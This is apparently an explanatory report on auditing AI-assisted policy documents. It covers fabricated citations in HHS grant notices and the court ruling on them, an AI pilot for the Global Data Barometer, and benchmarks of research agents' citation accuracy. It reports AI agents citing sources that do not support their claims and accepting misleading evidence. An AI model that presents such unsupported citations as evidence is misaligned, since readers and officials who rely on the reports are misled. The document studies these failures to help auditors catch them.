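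Most of the 17% came from the way the first program read the papers. It extracted text from PDF files, which often removes the spaces between words. A DOI followed by a web address became a single string ending in something like "URLhttps". The program looked up the entire string, found nothing, and recorded the identifier as invented. Of the 154 citations it classified as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and another 33 had lost part of the DOI. Titles without spaces also failed to match, and the program mistook pieces of tables and captions for references.

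The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 papers contained a third of all the references, including nine of the 13 fabricated ones.

Two further errors affected how İlter interpreted the result. The papers covered four and a half months, but the first version said 16 and took the steady rate over that time as a sign of lasting decay in the literature. The archived data also do not reproduce the averages that version gave for individual papers.

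For the second version, İlter read the bibliographies from the source files the authors used to typeset their papers and traced what the first program had flagged.

| What the 939 flagged citations were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works, confirmed automatically | 652 |
| Not matched to any reference, probably stray text | 208 |
| Real works with a wrong identifier, web pages and similar, or not checked | 42 |
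| Reviewed by hand, none fabricated | 37 |

The first program had therefore raised 939 alarms without finding a single one of the 13 fabricated references.

The new figure also has weaknesses. Only İlter reviewed the verdicts, which Claude had helped prepare, and most of them did not involve a separate search for the work. In its first pass, the program also accepted any reference whose title matched, without comparing the authors. A real title with invented authors would have passed, so the true rate may be somewhat above 0.14%. But the rate would reach the earlier 17% only if about 1,500 fabrications had been missed.

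Auditors of government documents usually have to work from PDFs, as the first version did, because agencies don't publish the source files. For such cases, İlter advises reporting extraction failures separately and checking a sample of the flagged references by hand before publishing any rate.

### Why false alarms outnumber real cases

When fabrication is rare, even an accurate checker's flags will mostly be false alarms. At İlter's rate of 0.14%, a list of 1,000 references would contain one or two fabricated ones. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of sound references would raise about 20 false alarms (0.02 × 998.6). Even if it caught every fabricated reference, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

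The same checker would look far better on the South African list. It would wrongly flag about one of the 61 sound references and correctly flag six, so 83% of its flags would be right. In general, if p is the share of references that are false, s is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of sound references that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

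A vendor who tests a checker on lists full of invented references will report a figure like 83%, but a department that runs the same checker on ordinary documents will get closer to 7%.

In İlter's results, the second program's first pass flagged 49 entries as possible fabrications, but only five were fabricated. It had put the other eight fabrications among 277 "partial matches" because their titles resembled those of real papers. To find all 13, İlter had to check the 326 entries in both groups, about 25 for every fabrication.

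This is a reasonable amount of work for 50 papers, and false alarms do little harm as long as someone looks into them before anyone makes an accusation. A second automated check can reduce the number of references to look into, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two programs that read the same garbled PDF text will tend to flag the same valid references.

Fabricated references also tend to cluster, with 11 of the 13 in two papers and none in 46 of the 50. A reviewer who confirms that one reference is fabricated should therefore check all the others in that document, not just a sample.

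## US teen pregnancy grants in court: checking whether sources support the policy

For 2026, the US Congress appropriated $101 million for local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy. After overheads, Congress requires three quarters of the money to go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation" (Tier 1) and the other quarter to developing and testing new ones (Tier 2). It set aside a separate $35 million for teaching abstinence, which the law calls "sexual risk avoidance".

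On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for both tiers under new rules. Every programme would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defines as "the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health". Three days later HHS terminated nearly all the existing grants, three years into five-year projects. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and the sex education group SIECUS sued. Their lawyers could not find five of the seven articles cited in the funding notices, at least not as HHS had cited them. On 19 August a federal judge blocked the new policy while the case continues.

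The extent of AI use in the notices is unknown, and no public evidence suggests that an AI research agent wrote them.

### What HHS cited for body literacy

The Tier 1 notice, HHS's *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026), requires separate lessons on female and male reproductive health. Some of the content is ordinary biology, such as the phases of the menstrual cycle, but some is contentious, such as teaching boys that "artificially stimulated arousal" may affect their brain development.

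HHS defended this approach by claiming that young women who don't understand their bodies are less able to make informed decisions about sex, that adolescents who receive body literacy education make healthier decisions, and that girls who receive it are "much more likely to remain abstinent". The abstinence claim matters most because only it connects the lessons to a specific behaviour that prevents pregnancy.

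Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, described the citation check in a sworn declaration attached to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On 4 July a legal assistant searched for all seven articles online. For those she could not find, she checked the cited journal issues and the authors' publication lists.

| Article as cited | What HHS cited it for | Result of the search |
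|---|---|---|
| Hall and others, 2012 | Poor understanding limits informed decisions | Apparently invented |
| Polis and Zabin, 2012 | Poor understanding limits informed decisions | Similar title in another journal |
| Manhart and others, 2011 | Healthier decisions (Tier 1), abstinence (Tier 2) | Similar title in another journal |
| Klaus, 2004 | Abstinence (Tier 1) | Apparently invented |
| Sinai and others, 2012 | Abstinence (both tiers) | Similar title in another journal |
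| O'Donnell, 2009 | How to encourage lifestyle change | Found as cited |
| Hebert-Beirne and others, 2017 | Understanding may bring confidence and informed decisions (Tier 2) | Found as cited |

There is strong evidence that the Hall article does not exist. HHS gave its pages as 1 to 8, but the print articles in that issue start at page 388, and Hall's CV does not list the title. The Klaus item is less certain because it was supposedly published by the Life Issues Institute, an anti-abortion group, not in a journal. The assistant found nothing on the institute's website, but the site may not list everything the institute published in 2004.

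### Comparing a source with the claim

Three of the citations name the wrong journal, which is easy to correct. But the plaintiffs also argue that the real articles don't support HHS's claims. Checking only whether the sources exist, as most checks on South Africa's draft policy did, wouldn't test that argument. A reviewer has to find the relevant passage in each article and compare its population, outcome and strength with the claim.

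Even finding the supporting passage is difficult here, because HHS gave no page for any specific finding, although it added a sentence of description to three of the footnotes. In the Manhart footnote, HHS credits "this study and related literature" without naming the related literature. If a reviewer can't find a passage, they should record the claim as unsupported until the author supplies one.

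The Manhart citation fails most clearly on the study's population. The real article is about "Urban 18-39-Year-Olds", but HHS's version of the title replaces those words with "Adolescents". That change made the study look relevant, so a reviewer who corrected the journal but not the title would have left the worst error in place.

The sources also cover the wrong outcomes. The real Manhart article is about concurrency, or overlapping sexual relationships, and HHS cited it for healthier decisions in one notice and abstinence in the other. The Sinai title describes a review of how well fertility awareness methods prevent pregnancy. Couples use these methods to avoid sex on fertile days, so the methods' success rate is little evidence of whether girls abstain. In its footnote, HHS describes the review as about knowledge and self-efficacy (confidence in one's own abilities), and a careful reader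 could spot the mismatch with the title without looking anything up.

"Much more likely to remain abstinent" is a claim that teaching has a large effect. Supporting it requires a comparison between girls who had the lessons and similar girls who didn't. The Manhart title mentions only "prevalence" and "correlates", and a correlation between knowledge and behaviour wouldn't show that lessons change behaviour. In its Tier 2 notice, *Rigorous Impact Evaluation of Programs to Prevent Teen Pregnancy* (2026), HHS itself tells applicants to evaluate their programmes with randomized trials or other designs that have a comparison group.

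Only the Klaus item would have passed these tests. HHS describes it as a programme evaluation in which girls who had fertility awareness lessons started having sex later than girls who had not. The population, outcome and comparison are all suitable, but the item apparently doesn't exist. An invented source can match a claim perfectly because it isn't limited by real findings, so a close match is reassuring only once somebody has obtained the paper.

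HHS also used the same sentence about abstinence in both notices, issued on the same day, but cited different sources for it. The Tier 1 notice cites Klaus and Sinai. In the Tier 2 notice, HHS replaced Klaus with Manhart, which it moved from the claim about healthier decisions. This suggests that somebody wrote the sentence first and added the references afterwards, the same suspicion that Deloitte's replacement footnotes raised.

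The real article by Polis and Zabin, about unmarried young adults who believe they are infertile, is a less clear case. People who wrongly think they can't conceive may not bother with contraception, so the article could partly support HHS's claim that misunderstanding the body affects decisions about sex. It would not show that lessons help, and young adults are not the adolescents these programmes teach. "Partial support" seems a fairer verdict than the plaintiffs' complete rejection. Talmor's declaration records that the article appeared in a different journal but doesn't explain why its content fails to support the claim.

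The two articles the assistant did find still need the same check. Judging by its title, the Hebert-Beirne study measured what girls knew after a course on pelvic health, but HHS cited it to support claims about confidence and informed decisions. O'Donnell's article defines health promotion, and a definition can explain an idea but can't show that it works.

### The same test for the plaintiffs and the judge

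The plaintiffs overstate some of their evidence. Hennepin County and the others call the grant programme an "enormous success" and cite a 68% fall in the teen birth rate between 2007 and 2023. But Congress created the programme through its 2010 budget, so the figure includes years before any grants. It also covers the whole country, while the programme has reached about 1.4 million young people. The programme may have succeeded, but we can't tell from this figure how much of the fall the grants caused.

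The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) contains a smaller slip. According to its introduction, HHS acknowledged a "near-absence of evidence" on body literacy as a way to prevent pregnancy, but in the Tier 1 notice HHS acknowledged a "near absence of body literacy education standards". The Tier 2 notice is closer to the judge's version, since its stated aim is to identify body literacy programmes that work.

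The judge, Christopher Cooper, also relied on a SIECUS declaration, which HHS had not rebutted, to find that abstinence-only teaching is generally ineffective. He added that the early evidence did not settle whether this holds for every age group and community. A court decides based on what the parties submit, so its opinion can't replace a systematic review of the research.

### Why the policy probably broke the law

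The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge checks whether the agency considered what Congress told it to consider, dealt with the important parts of the problem, and gave an explanation that fits the evidence, but may not replace the agency's policy with a better one. At this early stage, the plaintiffs had to show only that they were likely to win.

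The citations take up little of the 61-page opinion. On page 46, Cooper noted that HHS had, "remarkably", cited studies that seem either not to exist or not to support its claims. He treated this as one of several signs that HHS lacked evidence for requiring body literacy everywhere.

A larger problem was that the requirement did not fit the statute, which reserves Tier 1 money for replicating programmes that rigorous evaluations have proven effective. SIECUS had found no available programme that centred on body literacy and met HHS's evidence criteria, and HHS did not contest this. The requirement would therefore have been legally vulnerable even if all seven references had been sound.

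Cooper had similar doubts about abstinence because Congress had funded it separately. In his analogy, Congress gives $100 million to college sports and another $35 million to college bobsled, and an agency then spends all the general sports money on bobsled too.

HHS also failed to explain how a programme could prevent teenage pregnancy without discussing teenage sex. Auditors need to check whether legal sources support a policy, as they do with scientific ones. To justify letting parents withdraw their children from lessons, HHS cited *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a Supreme Court case about schools. Many of the funded programmes operate outside schools, and Cooper agreed with the plaintiffs that HHS had not explained why the case was relevant to those programmes.

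Vagueness was a separate ground. Grant holders had to align with priorities that oppose "gender ideology" and anything that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors, but HHS defined neither term. Hennepin County, which lost its grant over a curriculum called Love Notes, could only guess what it had needed to change. Another judge had struck down a similar HHS policy in October 2025, partly because it was too vague to follow.

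Finally, HHS had changed its policy without giving reasons. It shortened Tier 1 projects from five years to two and gave extra points to applicants who had never held a grant. It also stopped using its own review of which programmes work, although the new notice still sets criteria for evidence. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge and explain the change.

Cooper thought parts of the policy also contradicted the statute directly, but left that question for later. He did not rule on the plaintiffs' free speech claim.

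### Why HHS was answerable whether or not it used AI

Cooper called the pattern of citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he made no finding about how the citations got into the notices, and his opinion records no explanation from HHS. The pattern can't show whether a model drafted the notices, tidied the footnotes or supplied a paragraph that an official pasted in.

Who wrote the notices, and whether they used AI, made no difference to the ruling. HHS had to justify the notices because it had issued them and was using them to distribute public money. The plaintiffs didn't need to identify the official responsible or obtain anyone's chat records. In Australia, by contrast, Deloitte and its client spent weeks disputing what the firm had disclosed about AI.

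Court review also makes it harder for an agency to repair its justification later. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all teaching under the grants had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper rejected this because the notices required both, and a court can consider only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. The same rule should prevent HHS from defending the policy with better references found later. HHS could still produce its administrative record, the file of material it considered at the time, and show that officials had read the real articles. The court has not yet received the full record.

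The department had a similar problem earlier with the May 2025 "Make Our Children Healthy Again" assessment, led by its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The assessment's footnotes contained traces of OpenAI's tools. OrthoAtlanta's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, a reposted news story, links the two cases and cites The Washington Post's finding that the assessment relied partly on references nobody could verify. The extent of AI use in the assessment is also unknown. It was a broad report on children's health and did not itself award or withdraw money. Courts normally review only final decisions with legal consequences, so a reader who distrusted the assessment probably had nothing to challenge in court.

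### The government's defence and the limits of the order

In HHS's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the government argued mainly that this court should not hear the case. It described the notices as invitations to apply, not final decisions, and said the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge them because none had applied when they sued. It also argued that disputes over terminated grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims against the government.

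Cooper rejected the objections to reviewing the notices because the notices already disqualified the plaintiffs' existing programmes, so waiting for HHS to choose the winners would have achieved nothing. The government said that a full discussion of the merits was impossible on an emergency timetable. It also argued that an agency may change its priorities without proving that the new ones are better. Cooper agreed that it needs no such proof, but held that it must still give good reasons.

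The argument about the Court of Federal Claims partly succeeded. Cooper was unsure whether the grants counted as contracts, and therefore whether he had the power to restore them. SIECUS held no grant, so it could probably have avoided this obstacle, but it had not shown the irreparable harm needed for an emergency order.

Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) therefore bars HHS from implementing the new policy, including through the two notices, until he makes a final ruling, but it does not restore the terminated grants. OrthoAtlanta's headline, which describes the grants as "spared", is wrong about those HHS had already terminated. King County was studying a programme for young men in the legal and child welfare systems, and had expected the study's money to run out within two months. After three years of work, that study might have produced the kind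 of evidence that Tier 1 requires.

On 2 September the plaintiffs filed a motion to hold funds. HHS had planned to make the new awards on 30 September, the last day of the federal financial year, so the plaintiffs probably wanted to keep the 2026 money available while the case continues. HHS responded on 11 September and the plaintiffs replied on 16 September. Georgetown Law's record of the case lists no later filings, no decision on the motion and no final ruling.

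## The Global Data Barometer: agents answering the questions behind a country index

The Global Data Barometer is an index of how well countries govern, publish and use data for the public good, based on answers from experts in each country. Its *2nd Edition Report*, dated 15 May 2025, covers 43 countries. In June and July 2025, two researchers put some of the same questions to AI tools and compared the answers with the experts'. We therefore know which answers AI produced, whereas outsiders don't know how much AI contributed in the Deloitte, South African and HHS cases.

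### From a question to a score

Each indicator starts with an existence question, such as whether the country has a data protection law. The detailed questions, which the Barometer calls elements, cover points such as whether the law lets people take their data to another company. If the researcher answers "No" to the existence question, the survey software disables the elements. Some indicators also have a question about extent, or how widely something exists.

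The Global Data Barometer's survey manual also describes supporting questions, in which researchers explain their answers and give their sources. The Barometer publishes these explanations and sources with the answers, so a reader can trace a score back to a document. After the researchers finish, the survey is reviewed by a coordinator, then by a reviewer at headquarters, and then by the Barometer's team with outside partners who know the subject. Reviewers at each stage can send it back with comments.

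Davies (2023) explains in *What primary questions could the Global Data Barometer include* that researchers for the Barometer's predecessor, the Open Data Barometer, scored each country from 0 to 10 on a written scale. This was more flexible than asking smaller questions, but left more room for personal judgement. Smaller questions also make disagreements easier to settle. When two reviewers disagree about whether a law covers automated decisions, they can check its text, whereas scores of 5 and 7 for a country don't show what they disagree about.

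The existence question is the weak point of this design, because one mistaken "No" removes all the detailed answers that depend on it. A "No" is also hard to check, because the researcher has no law to point to and can only describe a search that found nothing. An auditor should therefore check the "No" answers first, especially those given by agents, which often stop searching too early.

The first edition covered 109 countries with 39 main indicators and over 500 sub-questions, producing more than 60,000 data points, according to The Living Library's *Global Data Barometer*. More than 100 national researchers worked on it. Indices like this depend heavily on aid money, and donors including the US aid agency USAID have withdrawn, so the two researchers wanted to know whether AI could do some of the work.

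### The three-phase pilot

The study uses four indicators of increasing difficulty. The evidence on data protection is usually a single law, while rules on data sharing are scattered across many laws and policies. The other two indicators cover the data themselves, on public procurement and land tenure, so whoever answers has to find the data online and check what can be done with them. Procurement data are often on one central site, but land records tend to be split between several systems.

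| Phase | Task | AI tools | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer detailed questions about a law the researchers supplied | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Data protection, 34 countries | 61.76% average match with experts |
| 2 | Find the relevant laws and policies | Research agents from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity | Data protection and data sharing, Brazil | All found the main data protection law, but none covered every type of data sharing |
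| 3 | Find the evidence and answer the questions | The same three agents | All four indicators, Brazil | 42% average mismatch with experts |

In the first phase, the model was given the text of each law and answered questions about it without doing its own research. It mostly agreed with the experts on basic provisions, such as data portability, where a specific clause settles the question. The model and the experts disagreed more about newer topics, such as group privacy and automated decisions, which a law may cover only implicitly or leave to other legislation.

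The second phase covered only Brazil, because the three research agents had no programming interface and someone had to type in each request by hand. All three agents found the data protection law, gave working links, and added related texts that could help with particular questions. One of ChatGPT's additions was a bill on artificial intelligence, Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023, so an auditor would have to make sure that nobody counted it as a law in force.

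The agents covered data sharing differently. Gemini examined Brazil's personal data laws in detail and treated everything else, including open data policy, as secondary. ChatGPT covered a wider range of topics, including sharing between government bodies, AI policy and personal data, but more superficially. A reader with only one of these reports would have got an unbalanced view of how Brazil shares data, with no way to notice.

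In the third phase, the mismatch was lowest for data protection, at "19%, or 2 out of 12 questions", and highest for land tenure, at "69%, or 17 out of 25 questions". These figures don't quite agree, since 2 out of 12 is 16.7% and 17 out of 25 is 68%. The percentages may be averages over the three agents, which would explain both differences. Three agents answering 12 questions give 36 answers, and seven mismatches among them would be 19.4%. For land tenure, 52 mismatches in 75 answers would be 69.3%. This is a guess, but the researchers archived their outputs, so anybody can test it. The discrepancy is too small to affect the finding, but recomputing every percentage that comes with a fraction is still worthwhile, because it takes seconds and can reveal that the two were counted differently.

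The mismatch was about 38% in the first phase, when agents were given the law, and 19% when they had to find it themselves. This difference doesn't show that agents do better when they find the law themselves, because the first phase used a different, cheaper model and covered 34 countries, while Brazil has a single well-known law that all the agents found easily.

The agents may also have had access to the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, before the second edition came out, although its training data may have included the first. But the research agents searched the web weeks after the Barometer published its report. A run log would show whether any of them opened the Barometer's website. Anyone who tests agents against a published index should block the index's website.

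### The "API Access" button

One of the Barometer's questions is whether users can get a dataset in bulk, meaning all at once. An agent answered this by citing a button labeled "API Access" on the relevant website. An API lets other programs request data. The agent could not click the button, so it could not know whether the API worked.

Even a working API would not have proved that bulk access exists, because many APIs return only one record or one page of results per request. A reference checker would have passed the citation, since the website is real and the button does carry that label. The citation is still misattributed evidence, because the label doesn't show that the data can be downloaded in bulk. To check the answer, a reviewer has to try to download the data and keep a dated record of what happened.

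Some newer agents can operate a website. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products as of December 2025, includes five that work through a browser. Such an agent could press the button, so this error should be easier to avoid now, although the agent would still have to determine that it needs to press it.

### Why a match with the experts isn't the same as accuracy

In several cases the model found relevant provisions in a long law that the expert had partly overlooked, so some mismatches were the expert's mistake. We can't work out how many from the match rate alone, because a rate of 62% could mean that either the model or the experts were wrong in all of the other 38% of cases. Presumably the model made far more of the errors, but someone has to check the answers against the law to find out.

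The agent and the expert can agree on a wrong answer, for example if both relied on the same inaccurate official summary. An auditor who checks only disagreements will miss these errors, so the sample should also include a few agreed answers.

Some agreement is also due to chance. If most of the right answers are "yes", a program that always answers "yes" will score well without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two coders, corrects for this:

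κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose all the questions were yes-or-no and the model and the experts each answered "yes" 70% of the time. They would then agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions, and a match rate of 61.76% would give a kappa of only 0.09. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, kappa would be 0.24. Neither value would be good enough for coding an index, though reliability on the basic provisions was evidently higher than average.

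### How one wrong answer changes a ranking

Most readers of an index look at the ranking, not the answers behind it. Suppose country A scores 70, 60, 50 and 40 on four equally weighted indicators and averages 55, while country B averages 58. If an agent misreads A's evidence on the last indicator and scores it 80 instead of 40, A's average rises to 65 and A overtakes B.

An error of size e in an indicator with weight w moves the total by w × e, in this case ¼ × 40 = 10 points. The countries change order whenever this shift exceeds the gap between them. With a gap of 3 points, any error above 12 is enough, far less than the 40 here. A false "No" to an existence question could shift the total more. If it reduced A's best score from 70 to 0, A's average would fall to 37.5.

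In an index with 39 equally weighted indicators, the same 40-point error would move the total by only about one point. Random errors across many indicators tend to cancel out, but systematic errors don't. An agent that takes every "API Access" button as proof of API access will raise the scores of countries with polished websites on many data indicators. If it searches better in English than in other languages, which the pilot didn't test, it will repeatedly miss evidence from the same countries. An auditor should therefore break down errors by country and language, since a low overall error rate can hide a large bias against a few countries.

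Errors can also pass from one index to another, and a source can be counted twice. The Blavatnik Index of Public Administration uses a World Bank dataset on government technology, which includes some figures from a cybersecurity index that Blavatnik already uses directly. To avoid counting those figures twice, the Blavatnik index calculates its own totals from the World Bank's raw data. Similarly, five sources that an agent has collected on a country could all rely on the same survey.

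Even if agents or experts answered every question correctly, the ranking would still be open to dispute, because much of it depends on how the index is defined. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.47 between the scores of five indices of countries' readiness for AI and digital technology, and 0.33 when two newer indices are added. India's best and worst ranks are 61 places apart, China's 31 and the United States' 4. This is partly because one index ranks 36 countries and another 183, so the same rank can mean very different things. The indices also measure different things. One mainly measures whether a government can use AI in its services, and another how well a society would cope with the disruption AI causes.

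### How well newer agents cite their sources

The pilot's tools are well over a year old. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 more recent models on research questions, though the current generation has since surpassed these too. For each citation, the researchers checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. An AI judge made the last two decisions.

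For every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Checking that the links work, as the Australian officials did with Deloitte's report, would have found almost nothing wrong with these reports.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. A long list of sources therefore doesn't show that a report is careful.

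The absolute figures are probably too pessimistic. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including some that the source may not have been meant to support. The judge also marked uncertain cases as failures, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions. Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy between 78% and 94% on one benchmark, and a top score of 65% for citation quality on another, DRACO. An agency would get a better estimate of how often its own agent miscites by checking a sample of its own reports.

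Some research systems consist of several agents, and information can be distorted as it passes between them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces the errors in three open-source systems to the agents that made them. In the system with a smaller model, agents at every stage invented material. In the two with stronger models, most of the errors were citation mistakes by the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. An auditor needs the messages between the agents as well as the final report, because one agent may have summarized a source correctly before another introduced the error.

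### RAND's test on policy reports

Agencies may also want a model to check whether a source supports a claim. The US research institute RAND tested how well models do this with policy reports. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave models claims to compare with the reports that the claims were based on. The models had to put each claim into one of six truthfulness categories, which distinguish, for example, between unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies and conflicting opinions.

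The systems chose the right category between 48% and 54% of the time, far better than the roughly 17% expected from guessing at random among six options. These scores aren't comparable with the pilot's 62%, because the pilot had fewer options, which made it easier to be right. A model that labeled a partly inaccurate claim unsupported would get no credit, even though it had correctly detected a problem with the claim.

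The result still matters for audits because the reviewer's response depends on the category. A reviewer has to source or remove an unsupported claim, correct a partly inaccurate one, and add a sentence about the other side where opinions conflict. Abdurahaman and colleagues tested baseline systems and expect that newer reasoning models or better retrieval might improve on them. They also recommend adding claims that draw on several reports, since the benchmark currently covers faithfulness to a single report but not weighing one report against another.

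### How agents weigh conflicting sources

Another benchmark, *DRNOISE* (2026), deals directly with conflicting sources. It contains 100 invented research tasks. In one, the agent must find the supplier that had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier, but an agent can work it out from certificates and delivery records, and a second set of records leads to the same answer, Brindle Components. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking trade article that names a different company.

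That one article misled most of the agents. Among the four models that did well without it, accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 96% to 26%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 89% to 1%. The agents had often found the correct records but trusted the article anyway. Telling them to verify the answer helped only partly.

The drop would probably be smaller on the real web, where correct summaries usually exist alongside false ones. But this kind of conflict is common in work on country indices. A ministry's press release may announce that the land register is open, while the register offers only a search box. The "API Access" label was a small example, because an agent could answer the question by reading the label, while testing the interface would have taken work.

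Agents can also apply different criteria to the same facts. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. In some runs, the researchers asked for special attention to long-term growth potential without saying how to judge it, and neither agent asked what this meant. When the agent built on an OpenAI model named a winner on growth, it took risk or predictability into account and chose Microsoft. The agent built on an Anthropic model looked at how fast each company was growing and chose Alphabet.

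Both answers are defensible, and a fact-checker might find no error in either report. The study had only six runs for each agent and prompt, and the agents had different tools and settings, so it doesn't show that one company's models generally favour speed over safety. It does show why the Barometer's detailed questions are worth keeping if agents ever answer them. An agent has far less freedom when it has to say whether a dataset is machine-readable than when it has to score a country's "openness" from 0 to 10, because for the score it would choose its own criteria, much as analysts choose their own statistical models.

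### Tests for misweighted evidence

A reviewer can find out what an agent left out by comparing the sources its searches returned, the pages it opened and the sources it cited. Sharma and Suchdev saved all these records, which show that the Anthropic agent opened no pages in any of its 18 runs and wrote its reports from search results alone. For every relevant source that the agent found but didn't use, the reviewer should note a reason, such as "out of date" or "same data as another source". If the agent repeatedly leaves out sources on one side without a good reason, the evidence is probably lopsided.

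This comparison can't reveal sources that never appeared in the search results. To estimate how many were missed, the reviewer can run a second agent and compare the two lists, using a method ecologists apply to animal populations. If one agent finds 8 data sharing policies, another finds 6, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The two lists contain 10 different policies, so about two are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both agents tend to find the same prominent policies and miss the same obscure ones.

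Sometimes the reviewer knows that sources exist but can't open them, for example because a land registry requires a login. Xiao and colleagues then replace the single estimate with a range. If a share ρ of the sources is out of reach, the rest have an average of m, and scores run from 0 to 100, the average for all of them must lie between

(1 − ρ) × m and (1 − ρ) × m + 100 × ρ

If the accessible sources give country A a score of 60 but a fifth of the sources are closed, its true score is somewhere between 48 and 68. Country B's 58 falls inside this range, so the evidence can't show which country is ahead.

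Another test is to remove one source at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. In the school breakfast example, the average score of the three trials was 0.2. Removing Northfield lowers it to 0, and removing either one of the two larger trials raises it to 0.3. The case for breakfasts depends entirely on Northfield, the smallest trial, and the report should state this.

With an agent, it's better to block the source and run the search again than to delete the citation from the finished report, because what an agent reads affects what it looks for next. Xiao and colleagues started pairs of runs with the same first query but a different order of documents. By the fourth search, 64% of the pairs were using different queries. In *DRNOISE*, blocking the false article amounts to restoring the original version of the task, which most of the models usually answered correctly. Blocking one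 article would fail as a test if another repeated the same false claim, so an auditor has to block sources with a common origin together.

The weights of an index need a similar test. Suppose country B scores 58 on all four indicators and A has its correct scores of 70, 60, 50 and 40. B leads by 3 points when the weights are equal. If the first indicator counts double, A's average becomes (2 × 70 + 60 + 50 + 40) / 5 = 58 and the countries are level. If it counts for even more, A leads. Publishing the ranking under several reasonable sets of weights lets readers see which positions stay the same. Where two countries swap places easily, it would be more honest to report a tie.

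In the last test, someone answers a random sample of the questions again without seeing the agent's answers. Sharma and Suchdev checked their own coding this way. A second coder labelled 8 of the 36 reports and 90 of the 450 search queries without knowing which agent or prompt had produced them. The two coders agreed on 45 of 48 labels for the reports, and their kappa on the queries was 1.00 for growth and 0.84 for resilience. After discussing their disagreements, they clarified the rule for resilience, and the first coder reapplied it to all 450 queries.

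For an index, a sample of 100 answers would measure a disagreement rate of 38% to within about ten percentage points. A third person should then decide the disputed answers, ideally without knowing which came from the agent. The Barometer's three rounds of review are no substitute, because each reviewer sees the original answer. If the researcher missed a clause on page 80 of a law, a reviewer who checks the cited passage will probably miss it too.

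### An index that used models to find its subjects

The AI Agent Index instead used language models to search for products that might qualify. The search produced 95 candidates, from which the researchers selected 30. Seven experts then filled in 45 fields for each product using public information. Later, GPT-5.2 with web search looked for inaccuracies in their entries, and people checked each of its suggestions against the sources.

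The experts also divided the work differently from the Barometer's researchers. Each was responsible for certain fields across all 30 products, so a strict expert was equally strict with everyone. The Barometer assigns researchers to countries, which gives it local knowledge and people who read the language, but a strict researcher can lower the score of a single country. (A single AI agent could apply the same standard to every country, as long as it understood all of them equally well.)

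A second expert reviewed every entry and found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or 2.7%. This is much lower than the disagreement rate in the Barometer pilot, but the two rates measure different things. The products' public documentation is often straightforward, and a reviewer who sees an existing answer is more likely to accept it than to reach it independently.

Models used to find candidates may miss some products, and reviewing the entries can't reveal those omissions. The authors tried to limit this risk by comparing their candidates with the previous year's index and other databases, and by consulting two experts on Chinese AI. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% had replied by publication, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments, so a company's silence is weak evidence that its entry is correct.

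## Project APE: policy evaluations written by agents and judged by AI models

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) is an archive of economics papers that agents write from start to finish and other AI models review and rank. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched it in early 2026, and the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich runs it to find out whether agents can evaluate real policies using public data. Big Muddy's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that the project exists because the vast majority of policies never get a rigorous evaluation. In *Following the Crowd* (2026), Zampa counted 1,000 papers in the archive on 13 April 2026.

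AI models wrote all of these papers and also reviewed them, so the main question is what a reader can conclude from one.

### From a policy question to a finished paper

Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes the pipeline, in which Claude Code performs most of the steps using Claude Opus 4.6, a model that newer ones have since overtaken. Claude Code generates research questions, which other models rank. It then downloads data from public sources, writes and runs the analysis in the statistical language R, drafts the paper and revises it in response to comments. If the data for a question are unavailable, the agent is supposed to switch to another question and never make data up.

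Each draft goes through six stages. Several "advisor" models check it independently, and further reviews cover the theory, the figures and tables, and the prose. Simulated referees then write academic journal-style reports, and the agent makes its final revisions. Eleven models from seven providers share the ranking, reviewing and judging, so that no model evaluates its own work.

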